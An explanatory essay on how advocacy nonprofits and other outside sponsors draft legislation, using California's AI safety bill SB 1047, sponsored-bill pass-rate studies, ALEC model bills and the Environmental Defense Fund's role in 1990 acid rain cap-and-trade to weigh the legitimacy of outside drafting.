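# Advocacy nonprofits as authors of technology legislation, and whether that is legitimate

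## What it means for a nonprofit to write a law, and when that is legitimate

Nonprofit advocacy groups in the United States often write bills that elected legislators then introduce. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, shows how closely the two can work. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and three nonprofits co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists those three separately from the technology companies and labor organizations that supported the bill and the industry associations that opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, a decision the co-sponsors lamented in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

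### Who does what in making a statute

The word "sponsor" can confuse readers because Congress and California use it differently. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is whoever brought them the bill, as the lobbyist Micheli (2019) explains in *Sponsored Bills*. The state's official glossary defines a sponsor as a legislator, individual or group who "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage." An outside sponsor is an organization that proposes or writes a bill and campaigns for it. The bill author is the elected legislator who introduces the bill and carries it through. The drafter is whoever writes the text, and may be the outside sponsor, an aide to the bill author, a government agency or a company's law firm.

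An outside draft goes through the legislature's own lawyers before it becomes law. In California, the nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel prescribes the form every bill must take. In Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel*, Micheli compares these attorneys to lawyers in private practice, with the legislator as the client. They may work from an interest group's draft if the legislator asks. They explain existing law and point out constitutional obstacles, but they do not add their own policy ideas. The U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel does the same work for members and committees, and refers the public to their representatives.

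Accounts differ on how much of the writing these offices do. Cross and Gluck (2020) credit the congressional offices with drafting the text of most federal legislation. But in a survey that Sitaraman (2015) cites in *The Origins of Legislation*, congressional staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts and another 25% to the White House and agencies. Both can be true because a first draft differs from the finished legal text. An outside group's draft can settle whom a law covers, what triggers a duty and who may sue, and the offices' lawyers then make those choices fit the existing code. Sitaraman, a law professor who had been senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, cautions that legislative counsel had good reason to overstate their role in their answers to the survey.

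After a bill is introduced, committees hold hearings and amend the text, and then both houses vote. The bill author keeps a large say over amendments. When a stray phrase was left in SB 1047 after earlier amendments, the committee recorded Wiener's agreement to strike it. The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house, which the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls extremely rare. In the federal system, the president has the veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* states that many people may help draft a bill, but only a member may introduce it.

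Press accounts tend to use "wrote the bill" for several activities that should be distinguished. A group can suggest a law without offering any statutory text. The California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California* describes a process in which a citizen or group can suggest a law and the Legislative Counsel drafts it. A group can also comment on a text that somebody else wrote. In 2013, after contaminated drugs from a compounding pharmacy had killed 32 people, the staff of the US Senate's health committee posted a draft law online and asked for comments before any senator introduced it.

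Endorsing a bill takes even less involvement. When Wiener introduced a second AI safety bill, SB 53, in 2025, California State Assembly staff listed Anthropic, an AI developer, among its supporters and three nonprofits as its sponsors. Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to act on a bill, and a group can lobby hard for one it did not help write.

Outside sponsors usually do several of these things at once, and no one checks how the term "sponsored" is used. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a 2015 investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster, found no rule in either house that requires legislators to disclose a sponsor or what the sponsor did. Two people at a private meeting in Senator Jerry Hill's office told KQED that airlines had drafted language for a bill on aircraft taxes. Hill introduced a bill after the meeting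 and did not label it as sponsored. He considers a bill sponsored when lobbyists control it throughout, including which amendments to accept, and he was making those decisions himself.

The word "nonprofit" also covers several kinds of organization. A membership group, such as the Sierra Club, has dues-paying members who can vote for its board or quit. A staff-run expert group, such as the Center for AI Safety, has researchers, lawyers and donors, but usually no voting members. KQED identified the center's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor of SB 1047. A university center, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is staffed by academics who have reputations to protect and answer to a university. A rich individual can also set up a campaign body to get one law passed, as the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart did for privacy in California. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) organization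 can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby freely and usually need not name its donors publicly, but gifts to it are generally not deductible.

### What would make such a law legitimate

Whether nonprofits should write law is a question about legitimacy. Normative legitimacy concerns whether people ought to accept a law, or an organization's influence on it, while perceived legitimacy concerns whether they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces an influential version of the perceived sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its participants believed in it.

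Rasmussen and Reher (2023), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran survey experiments on perceived legitimacy in the UK, the United States and Germany. Consulting interest groups made citizens see a decision process as more legitimate, but the benefit shrank when some types of group took part much more than others. For nonprofits that draft laws, this suggests that the public may object less to outside groups being involved than to one type of group dominating. The experiments do not show whether such objections are justified.

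The two senses of legitimacy can conflict. In 2010 the *San Jose Mercury News* reported that 39% of California bills in the 2007–08 session had sponsors. KQED counted 15% for 2013–14, and one legislator's chief of staff explained the difference by saying the Capitol had learned from the bad press to stop identifying so many bills as sponsored. The two newsrooms may have counted differently, so the real size of the drop is uncertain. But if the aide is right, offices protected the public's good opinion of their bills by hiding a fact people needed to judge them.

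The most widely used criteria for judging normative legitimacy come from the study of the European Union. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes two grounds on which people in modern democracies accept rules they dislike. Input legitimacy means that the process of governing responds to the preferences of the governed, and output legitimacy means that policies effectively solve problems the governed have in common. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this left out the process between the public's demands and the finished policy. Schmidt called the legitimacy of that process throughput legitimacy and looked for accountability, transparency and openness to organized citizens. Schmidt's *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) set out five criteria for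 it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

These become three tests for a bill that a nonprofit drafts. The input test is whose interests were represented in the drafting, whether through elected members, a group's own membership or some other way. The process test, another name for throughput, is whether people outside the drafting group could find out who was drafting and had a real chance to change the result. The output test is whether the law works.

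Schmidt admits that interest groups are hard to place in this scheme. They belong to input when they carry their constituents' concerns to officials, to throughput when they take part directly in the decision, and even to output if their recommendations become policy. A nonprofit that drafts a bill may do all three with one document. In Schmidt's account, legitimacy at the EU level rests mainly on good results and on consulting interest groups, while electoral input comes largely from the member states. American legislatures have their own elections, so a nonprofit there influences a body that already has a claim to speak for voters.

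A hypothetical bill shows how the tests can give different results. Six toxicologists at a small nonprofit want lead out of school drinking water. They write a bill that requires every school in the state to install certified filters and publish yearly test results. They don't consult parents or school districts. A friendly legislator introduces the bill in the last week of the session, and it passes without a hearing. Three years later, lead in school water has fallen by 90 percent. The output is excellent, but the process was closed. The input was thin because, although elected members voted, the districts that had to pay had no say in the bill.

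Suppose instead that the toxicologists publish their draft and the committee holds hearings on it around the state, where parents, plumbers and school districts all win changes. One change, requested by the poorest districts, exempts pre-1960 buildings, where the work would cost most. Those buildings have the lead pipes, so the law leaves most of the lead in place even though the process was open and everyone had a say.

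Scharpf holds that strength on one dimension cannot fully make up for weakness on another, which would leave both versions of the lead bill defective. Schmidt is more hopeful and thinks the three dimensions can reinforce one another. The example gives some support to her view, since the hearings could also have shown the committee where the old pipes were and led it to pay for the filters instead of exempting the schools. Scharpf also argues that a policy needs more justification the more it takes from people, so rules that cut into life, liberty or property need a stronger claim than rules that leave nobody's important interests worse off. A nonprofit that writes heavy penalties into a bill therefore has more to justify than one that clarifies a definition. The output test is also hard to apply on the day of the vote, because nobody can observe the results yet. A drafter who appeals to results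 is asking legislators to trust a forecast, usually the drafter's own.

### The basic arguments for and against

One argument for outside drafting is that legislators have little time and knowledge. Sitaraman describes House aides who each cover subjects spanning several committees, and concludes that members of Congress make decisions but almost never write legislative text themselves. Ken Cooley, a California assemblyman who carried a bill on the state's carbon market, told KQED, "I am certainly not an energy expert." Even a powerful committee chairman may prefer someone else's draft. In 2009 President Obama suggested to Representative Barney Frank that the administration write the first version of the financial reform that became the Dodd-Frank Act, because the subject was so complex, and Frank gladly accepted.

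Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that California legislators use fewer group-written bills as they gain experience. This is what we would expect if outside drafts make up for knowledge that new legislators lack, but experienced members may also simply have more projects of their own.

Defenders add that elected officials stay in charge. Micheli, a lobbyist with an interest in this view, points out that the legislator who authors a bill decides whether to carry it, that 119 other legislators and the governor can influence its wording, and that only the author's name is on it. The legal point is correct. Outside drafting can also help people whom legislatures tend to neglect. *Statutes and Special Interests*, an empirical study of advocacy in federal Indian law, found that advocates' influence at the hearing stage greatly raised a bill's chance of enactment, and argued that underrepresented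 groups can use the legislative process to change the law.

The vote is the weak part of this argument. According to their own staffs, members of Congress mostly do not read bills. They rely on summaries, some of which outside groups write to persuade them. So members may approve the outline of a policy while the drafter's wording determines what the policy is.

Critics focus on that wording because whoever supplies the starting text decides what everyone else will argue about. Lawmakers amend what is on the page and may never discuss an approach the drafter didn't consider. Rubin (2018) proposed that committees hold hearings and look at a range of solutions before considering any statutory language. Much of a starting text can survive into the final bill. Citigroup's lobbyists offered lawmakers draft language for a bill to loosen the Dodd-Frank rules on derivatives, and 70 of the 85 lines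 in the final House bill reflected the bank's recommendations, according to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013). Citigroup is not a nonprofit, but the method is the same, so anyone who objects to its draft and welcomes a nonprofit's needs to explain the difference.

Secrecy makes the objection stronger. Legislative offices in California can ask the state's lawyers to draft "unbacked" bills, which no member has yet agreed to introduce, and lobbyists go through those offices to get bills written. In KQED's *Details Fuzzy on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*, the Loyola law professor Jessica Levinson accused legislators of "outsourcing their jobs to people in the shadows." But Capitol insiders told KQED that the service helps less influential groups that cannot afford lawyers, so ending it would hurt them as well as the powerful.

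Defenders can fairly reply that the staff and agency officials who write most other bills are also unelected. But a member of Congress hires the aides who draft in the member's name and gives legislative counsel their instructions, while an outside drafter answers to a board, donors and perhaps a membership. The legislator can only change or refuse the outside drafter's text. That power gives the legislator substantial control when someone on staff can question the draft and other interests have seen it in time to object. It gives very little when the nonprofit's text is the only one available, nobody knows where it came from, and only its drafters understand it.

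## How an outside draft gets into a legislature, and how often it passes

California is the best place to follow an outside draft from start to finish, because committee staff there often name the group behind a bill when they analyze it. Rosenhall reported in *Interest groups often write legislation*, a 2013 *Sacramento Bee* investigation, that most states do not ask legislators who wrote the bills they introduce.

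### From an idea to an introduced bill

A group that wants a problem solved often writes the whole bill before any legislator is involved. Michelle Castro, a lobbyist for the Service Employees International Union, told Rosenhall that the union's routine was to write a fact sheet, then knock on the doors of legislators who might care about the subject, committee chairs if possible. Writing first lets the group control the starting text and settle disagreements among its allies in private. In 2013 the San Manuel Band of Mission Indians wanted a law to legalize internet poker, and an association of gaming tribes emailed its 53-page draft to member tribes for comment. At that point the public record contained only a "spot bill," a five-sentence placeholder that named no sponsor and had no rules for poker.

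The group then needs a legislator to introduce the bill, and it may not find one. Some legislators turn Castro down because they don't want to be associated with a union. But a group can ask many others. Of the 122 people who served in the California legislature in 2007–08, only the Republican senator Tom McClintock refused to introduce any sponsored bills, according to de Sá (2010), in *How lobbyists have taken over the legislative process*, part of a *San Jose Mercury News* series. Robert Hertzberg, a former Assembly speaker, complained that lobbyists gave new legislators ideas that earlier ones had seen many times. He made lobbyists fill in a form stating how often the bill had already been tried.

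Sometimes the legislator approaches the group. Senator Mark Leno told Rosenhall that politicians who have already written a bill may seek sponsors to improve its chances. He had asked the NAACP to sponsor his bill reducing punishment for drug possession because the issue heavily affected Black and Latino communities.

The legislature's lawyers then put the text into statutory form. They rarely stop a draft, and they may leave the wording almost untouched. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said his staff frequently copy from model bills, the ready-made texts that groups offer to many legislatures. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the drafting staff a campus speech bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated." Both cases come from a 2019 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, USA TODAY and *The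 Arizona Republic*.

When the legislature's lawyers turn a group's draft into a bill, the group also benefits because the legislator who introduces it can truthfully say that those lawyers wrote it. Senator Jerry Hill said this about a 2013 bill on biosimilars, which are near copies of complex injected drugs. Several of its key paragraphs almost matched those in bills in Indiana, North Dakota and Virginia, where legislators said that the drug companies Genentech and Amgen had brought them the text. Hill said that nobody had handed him a bill and that the similarities came from a wish for consistent health policy.

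### Through committee to the governor

Next the bill needs a hearing, and the group supplies most of what the author needs for one. Its lobbyists write the talking points, find witnesses and often lead the testimony. Some know the bill better than the author does. When a reporter asked how Senator Lou Correa's bill on drugged driving would punish people, the president of the California Police Chiefs Association answered from the stage, and the association's lobbyist added to the answer from the audience. Few bills get enough public attention to test such answers. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that tracks every word spoken in the California legislature, reported that public discussion of a bill averaged 32 minutes that year.

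The main check at this stage is the committee staff's analysis. In 2007–08 the PowerFlare Corporation sponsored a bill requiring the Highway Patrol to replace its flares with electronic beacons. Staff pointed out that PowerFlare made the beacons, and the bill died in committee. But legislators can ignore a damning analysis. The Plumbing Manufacturers Institute sponsored a bill that put its industry in charge of testing faucets for lead, and a committee consultant described it as a way to subvert what legislators had thought they were enacting. More than 50 public health and consumer organizations protested, but the bill became law in September 2008.

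Bills that cost the state money must also pass an appropriations committee, which can hold a bill back or change its terms. In August 2025, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), the committee held two bills by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, on beverage containers and distance education, and postponed a third until the following year. It approved his ride-hailing insurance bill only with a limit of $60,000 per person and on condition that another bill also became law. A sponsor whose bill is changed in this way has to decide whether to keep supporting it.

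Legislators can amend a bill at any time, in committee or on the floor. A sponsor that works closely with the author hears about proposed changes early and can say which ones it would accept. Opponents use amendments to narrow the bill, and another group can use them to bring in its own text. In 2007 a California bill set out how the state would spend a $2.8 billion housing bond. In the last days of the session a different version appeared, at the urging of a lobbyist for the Anschutz Entertainment Group, which owned a sports arena in Los Angeles. It let some of the housing money pay for parks, landscaping and sidewalks around the arena. The Senate passed it after midnight and the Assembly at 3:26 a.m., though the lead staff member of the Assembly's housing committee had heard that the issue was dead.

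An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, and an urgent one needs 54 and 27. Sponsors write floor speeches, line up votes and collect letters of support. Letters cost little, so small groups can use them too.

The last obstacle is the governor. By the California Globe's count, an average of 45% of introduced bills reached the governor's desk over 33 years, and governors signed about 82% of those. These rates imply that roughly 37% of introduced bills became law, a useful baseline for judging sponsored ones.

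### How often sponsored bills pass

Kroeger used California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of introduced bills listed an outside sponsor, as did over 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills therefore passed at least 2.25 times as often as the rest. For example, if 300 of 1,000 bills became law and 60% of those laws had sponsors, then 180 of the 400 sponsored bills passed (45%), compared with 120 of the 600 others (20%). With the same shares, the ratio is the same for any number of bills and laws.

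The *Mercury News* count for 2007–08 gives nearly the same ratio. De Sá reported that almost half of 1,883 sponsored bills became law, compared with about one in five of the 2,982 bills with no listed sponsor.

KQED later reported that 60% of the sponsored bills in that session became law, but in de Sá's article, 60% is the share of new laws that had sponsors. By the article's numbers, a little under half of the 1,883 sponsored bills became law, or about 900, as did a fifth of the 2,982 unsponsored bills, or about 600. Sponsored bills therefore made up about 900 of 1,500 new laws, or 60%. California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*, which summarized the investigation when it came out, also gave the pass rates as roughly half and about 20%.

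KQED counted 712 sponsored bills in 2013–14, and 67% of them became law, compared with 43% of all bills. Without the sponsored bills, the pass rate was about 39%. Two other counts cover the years in between. Consumer Watchdog's *Good-Government Groups Call for Reforms After Mercury News Investigation* gives the newspaper's figures for the next session, when 37% of bills and more than half of new laws had sponsors. Rosenhall found sponsors on 27% of bills in 2011–12, and about 60% of those became law, roughly double the rate for other bills. The last column of the table uses the same arithmetic as above.

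| Years | Count | Bills listing a sponsor | Pass rate of sponsored bills, as a multiple of the rate for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2014 | Kroeger | 40% | at least 2.25 |
| 2007–08 | de Sá | 39% | about 2.4 |
| 2009–10 | Consumer Watchdog | 37% | over 1.7 |
| 2011–12 | Rosenhall | 27% | about 2 |
| 2013–14 | KQED | 15% | about 1.7 |

The share of bills with a listed sponsor fell steeply after 2010, but that does not mean groups stopped writing bills. Staff learn who sponsored a bill from a background form, and the legislator's office that fills it in can leave the name off. Some committees also report sponsors more consistently than others. The counts also used different methods. KQED searched the text of 20,214 analyses for variations of "sponsored by," so it would have missed groups that staff credited in other words. The *Bee* worked with Capitol Track, a company that monitors legislation.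 Legislators have shown little interest in better records and killed two lobbying transparency bills in 2026, according to CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026).

Kroeger's data suggest that at least part of the decline comes from how sponsored bills were counted. To test for hidden sponsors, Kroeger relabeled some failed, unsponsored Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 as sponsored in the article's *Supporting Information*. Relabeling half of all such bills would have raised the sponsored share to 60%. If 60% to 80% of unsponsored bills failed, the share before relabeling must have been between about 33% and 43%. The three newspaper and radio counts for the same years average 26%. Sponsors concentrate on the Assembly, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

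### Whether sponsors cause bills to pass

Sponsors might help bills pass, or they might choose bills that would have passed anyway. To separate these explanations, Kroeger matched each sponsored bill with a similar unsponsored one, based on length, number of cosponsors, whether the bill was urgent or local, and whether its author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills were still about 40 percentage points more likely to become law.

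That figure includes bills sponsored by state agencies and cities, which do especially well. Bills with at least one sponsor from outside government, such as a nonprofit, company, or union, had an advantage of only 17 to 21 points, so this smaller figure is the relevant one for nonprofits. The agencies' success suggests that campaign money does not explain why sponsored bills pass more often, because California bars public agency lobbyists from contributing to candidates.

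Kroeger also compared legislators with themselves over time. For each additional group-sponsored bill a member introduced, 0.57 more became law, compared with 0.16 for each additional bill without a sponsor. So the gap can't come only from groups seeking out the most effective legislators.

Matching can still pair bills with very different prospects. Two bills can be equally long and urgent even if one fixes a typing error in the education code and the other sets two industries against each other, and lobbyists can tell the difference. Leno also looked for sponsors after he had written his bill, and an author who works that hard might have passed it without them. Hertzberg's complaint about recycled ideas suggests that some lobbyists keep pushing bills with poor prospects, which would lower the pass rate of sponsored bills.

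Sponsorship could also look more effective than it is if groups keep their names off bills they expect to fail. In Kroeger's test, counting 15% of the failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored cut the advantage in the 2009–14 Assembly data from 44 points to 28, and counting 50% as sponsored eliminated it. Kroeger considers an error that large very unlikely and argues that California offices follow a strong norm of naming sponsors, even embarrassing ones. One bill analysis named the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, and in the 1980s others named fake companies that the FBI had set up to catch legislators taking bribes. That norm may have weakened after 2010, but probably not enough to erase the whole gap. Outside groups likely do improve a bill's chances, but by less than the 17 to 21 points that matching gives.

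### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that the two usual explanations for lobbyists' influence, that they buy votes or change minds, do not fit the facts. The evidence for vote buying was weak. One careful study of farm bills found that political action committees, which collect and give campaign money, had increased their contributions by only $180 around the 1985 vote and $130 around the 1990 vote. Persuasion is also a poor explanation because lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. And groups with little money or membership, such as the Center for Science in the Public Interest, still got plenty of access.

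Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to allies. They assume that legislators have to work to influence policy, have limited time and staff, and care about several issues, some more than others. A lobbyist who provides information, political intelligence and labor reduces the time and staff a legislator needs to work on one of those issues.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours to divide between housing and water, and each hour produces one unit of progress on either. A water group offers to draft the text, find the witnesses and track the votes, so that each hour spent on water now produces two units. The legislator's goals haven't changed, but if her office splits its time evenly, it now makes 100 units of progress on water instead of 50. It could also spend fewer hours on water and still make more progress on both issues than before. Hall and Deardorff compare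 the help to a matching grant, because the group's labor adds to effort that the legislator also has to make. A legislator who opposes the group's aims would spend no hours on water, leaving nothing to match, which explains why lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them.

The theory weakens the charge that outside drafters control legislators, because it describes legislators as pursuing their own goals. It also implies a less obvious kind of influence, since most legislators have more goals than they can work on, and groups with the resources to help affect which ones get attention. A cause with no organized group behind it gets no subsidy. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon. Their account is easier to apply to a bill the legislator already cared about than to one like the asbestos bill that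 Michigan's Joe Haveman introduced after a lobbyist approached him. Haveman liked the draft, but said it "had nothing to do with my passion for anything."

### Model bills and inexperienced legislators

If the subsidy theory is right, legislators with the least help of their own should rely most on outside drafts. The best evidence concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that conservative activists founded in 1973. By 2014 it had about 2,000 state legislators as members, most of them Republicans. Legislators paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Legislators and companies write model bills together on task forces, and the companies have sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators preferred. ALEC makes no campaign contributions, so researchers can more easily separate the effect of its drafts and research from the effect of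 money.

Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), used a leaked ALEC scorecard from 1995 that recorded 231 enactments of its model bills. States enacted more of them when their legislators spent less of their time on policy and had less money for staff. Among 1,236 legislators in ten states, ALEC models made up an estimated 17% of the bills introduced or signed on to by those with no committee leadership post, against 7% for those with three or more. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% against 10%, but too small to detect among the most liberal. An Oregon representative, Gene Whisnant, called ALEC a great resource for someone whose staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

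The study has limits. ALEC compiled the scorecard itself, although Hertel-Fernandez checked ten states and found real laws to match nearly all the entries. The data cover a single year, and no liberal group worked on a similar scale for comparison. Hertel-Fernandez also says that the data cannot show whether the same legislators would have passed fewer ALEC bills with more staff. California's experience suggests that they would have. In 1990 its voters passed Proposition 140, which imposed term limits and cut the legislature's budget. Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton studied the results in an article whose title states their conclusion, *Legislative capacity limits interest group influence* (2024).

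The 2019 investigation compared nearly a million bills with known model bills and found at least 10,000 near copies over eight years, more than 2,100 of which became law. Copying on this scale can leave legislators unaware of whose work they are backing. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had signed on to 72 of the copies, only one of them as main author. Colleagues who circulate memos to attract cosponsors do not have to disclose who wrote a bill. About a fifth of the copies passed, well below the rate for sponsored bills in California. Bills may do better when a group stays to lobby for them, but states differ so much in how many bills they pass that the comparison is only suggestive.

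### Nonprofits beside trade associations

The mix of sponsors depends on who runs the legislature. In Democratic-controlled California, Rosenhall found that unions and liberal public interest groups, such as advocates for the poor or for animal welfare, appeared most often as sponsors in 2011–12. Trade associations, local governments and state agencies were also common. Nationally, most of the copied model bills came from industry and conservative groups, and their share was even larger among the copies that became law. This pattern fits the subsidy theory, which holds that groups help legislators who already agree with them. But disclosure habits probably exaggerate the nonprofits' share in California. The political analyst Dan Schnur told Rosenhall that legislators advertise support from nurses and firefighters more readily than support from tobacco companies.

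Business sponsors do not seem to do much better than others once a legislator agrees to author their bill. Companies and industry trade groups sponsored more than 500 of the 1,883 sponsored bills in 2007–08. In the Assembly, 51% of the bills from private interests became law, and in the Senate about 43% did. All sponsored bills together passed at almost the same rate, so the other sponsors, including nonprofits, unions and public agencies, must have done about as well on average. Agencies may have raised that average, since Kroeger found that their bills do best.

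Unions have advantages that a small nonprofit usually lacks. CalMatters found that the California Labor Federation got its way on 67% of the bills it supported or opposed in 2023–24, and unions had given sitting legislators' campaigns at least $22 million since 2020. A staff-run nonprofit with no voting members and no campaign fund has to rely on its draft, its research and its staff's time.

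## Supplying the policy design: environmental groups

A group with no campaign money to give can still help draft legislation if it offers a detailed solution to a problem that officials cannot solve. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) did this with acid rain. Scientists founded it in 1967 to fight the pesticide DDT in court, and by the 1980s it employed economists as well as lawyers. Other environmental groups thought this eccentric, and EDF's president, Fred Krupp, recalled the leader of one calling economics an advanced form of brain disease.

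Acid rain forms when sulfur dioxide, mostly from coal-burning power plants, turns to acid in the air and falls on lakes and forests downwind. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills on it before 1989, and none passed, according to *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, a University of Pittsburgh case study by McCauley, Barron and Coleman. The Reagan administration opposed new controls, and Congress was split by region. States that mined high-sulfur coal wanted any law to require scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, at every plant, because plants with scrubbers could go on burning local coal. Western states with cleaner coal did not want to pay for the East's cleanup.

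### How cap-and-trade works

EDF proposed letting power companies choose how to cut their emissions. Under cap-and-trade, the government caps total emissions and issues one-ton permits, called allowances, that add up to the cap. At the end of the year, a plant must hand in an allowance for every ton it emitted. It can buy or sell allowances, or save them for later.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons a year, and the government wants to halve the total. The first can switch to cleaner coal and cut up to 90 tons at $100 a ton. The second needs new equipment and can cut only at $500 a ton. If the government orders each plant to cut 50 tons, they spend $30,000 together. If it instead gives each plant 50 allowances and lets them trade, the first plant cuts 90 tons, keeps 10 allowances for what it still emits, and sells the other 40 to the second. Both plants are better off than under the order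 if the price is between $100 and $500 an allowance. The table uses $300.

| | First plant | Second plant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts: tons emitted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal cuts: cost | $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Trading: tons emitted | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Trading: cost of cutting | $9,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Trading: allowance sales | receives $12,000 | pays $12,000 | $0 |
| Trading: final cost | gains $3,000 | $17,000 | $14,000 |

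The total is the same 100 tons at less than half the cost. How the government divides the allowances does not affect this result. If it had given 30 to the first plant and 70 to the second, the first would still cut 90 tons, and only the payments would change. A legislature can therefore give extra allowances to a reluctant member's district without adding pollution, if it takes them from someone else. The drawback is that people near the second plant live with 90 tons of pollution instead of 50.

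EDF did not invent emissions trading. Economists had worked out the theory in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been running small trading programs since 1974, which *Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (Gorman and Solomon 2002) lists. But nobody had yet turned the theory into a national program that a divided Congress might pass.

### Project 88

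In May 1988 two members of EDF's board, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, walked through New York with David Roe of EDF's staff and Wirth's husband Tim, a Democratic senator from Colorado. They complained that the presidential candidates were ignoring the environment. Teresa Heinz's husband John, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, joined them for coffee, and the group decided to produce a report, Project 88, that the candidates would have to discuss.

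On June 17 the senators hired Robert Stavins, a former EDF economist finishing a doctorate at Harvard. He recruited specialists to write short papers, including one on acid rain by the economist Thomas Tietenberg, and had a full draft by August 10. The project had modest funding, from sources including the Carnegie Corporation and the Richard King Mellon Foundation. Teresa Heinz recalled that the two senators raised $100,000 from foundations in a single day. John Heinz noticed that none of the reviewers came from business and added executives from companies such as DuPont, Monsanto and the steelmaker USX.

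Elected officials had final say over the text even at this stage. Heinz opposed a tax on waste, so his aide Andrew McElwaine told Stavins to take it out. But Heinz let the report recommend trading, even though it would push power plants away from his own state's coal and the miners' union had recently endorsed him for reelection. The project's funding does not easily explain that choice. Access was the more valuable resource, because a group without two senators' wives on its board could have raised the same $100,000 and never gotten its report to the White House.

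Project 88 failed at its original purpose because the candidates never debated it. But George H. W. Bush had promised in August to cut sulfur emissions by millions of tons, and after he won in November, his advisers needed a way to keep the promise. His counsel, C. Boyden Gray, already knew Krupp and both senators. Within a week of the election, Gray told *The New York Times* that Bush would use market incentives.

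### Who wrote the acid rain title

Several people and offices have a claim to Title IV, the acid rain part of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. The strongest claims for EDF concern the first drafts. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*, Krupp telephoned Gray to suggest emissions trading, and Gray put EDF staff to work drafting legislation before the Reagan administration had left office. EDF's *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming* (1997) says that EDF lawyer Joseph Goffman "co-authored the original proposal" with EDF economist Dan Dudek. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) is more cautious, saying that Dudek and Goffman worked closely with the White House to develop the initial proposal. Stavins had directed Project 88, so he had no reason to play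 down EDF's part.

The administration then wrote its own bill. Roger Porter, Bush's domestic policy adviser, led a team of at most 15 people from the White House, EPA and the Energy Department. They used Project 88 mainly to argue against EPA officials who preferred to choose the technology for each plant. One of Gray's deputies, John Schmitz, thought he had carried a copy to every meeting.

EDF did not control the wording. The White House's first version had no cap on total emissions. It limited only the emission rate at the dirtiest plants, so a plant that burned more coal could have emitted more sulfur. Nancy Kete, who managed EPA's acid rain program, realized that the two sides had been "talking past each other for months." EDF refused to support a bill without a cap, because allowances are worth nothing unless they are scarce. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was furious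 and predicted that a cap would shut down the economy, but Bush accepted it. Bush also overruled advisers who wanted to cut emissions by eight million tons and chose ten million, the figure that environmental groups had demanded for years. Project 88 had set no figure. Brian McLean, a career EPA official, contributed another essential part. He proposed that the agency stop reviewing individual trades, put a monitor on every plant and check at the end of the year that allowances matched emissions.

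Congress then worked on the administration's text. In *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, Garrett and Winner (1992) trace the House bill directly to the administration's, which Representative John Dingell introduced in July 1989. Accounts of the Senate bill conflict. Garrett and Winner report that the environment committee took its acid rain provisions from the administration bill, whereas McCauley and colleagues write that the committee's bill had no emissions trading. Garrett and Winner's account is probably more reliable, because they worked from the bills two years after the law passed, while McCauley and colleagues relied heavily on interviews from 2005 to 2007. The accounts may also differ because the committee changed the provisions after borrowing them.

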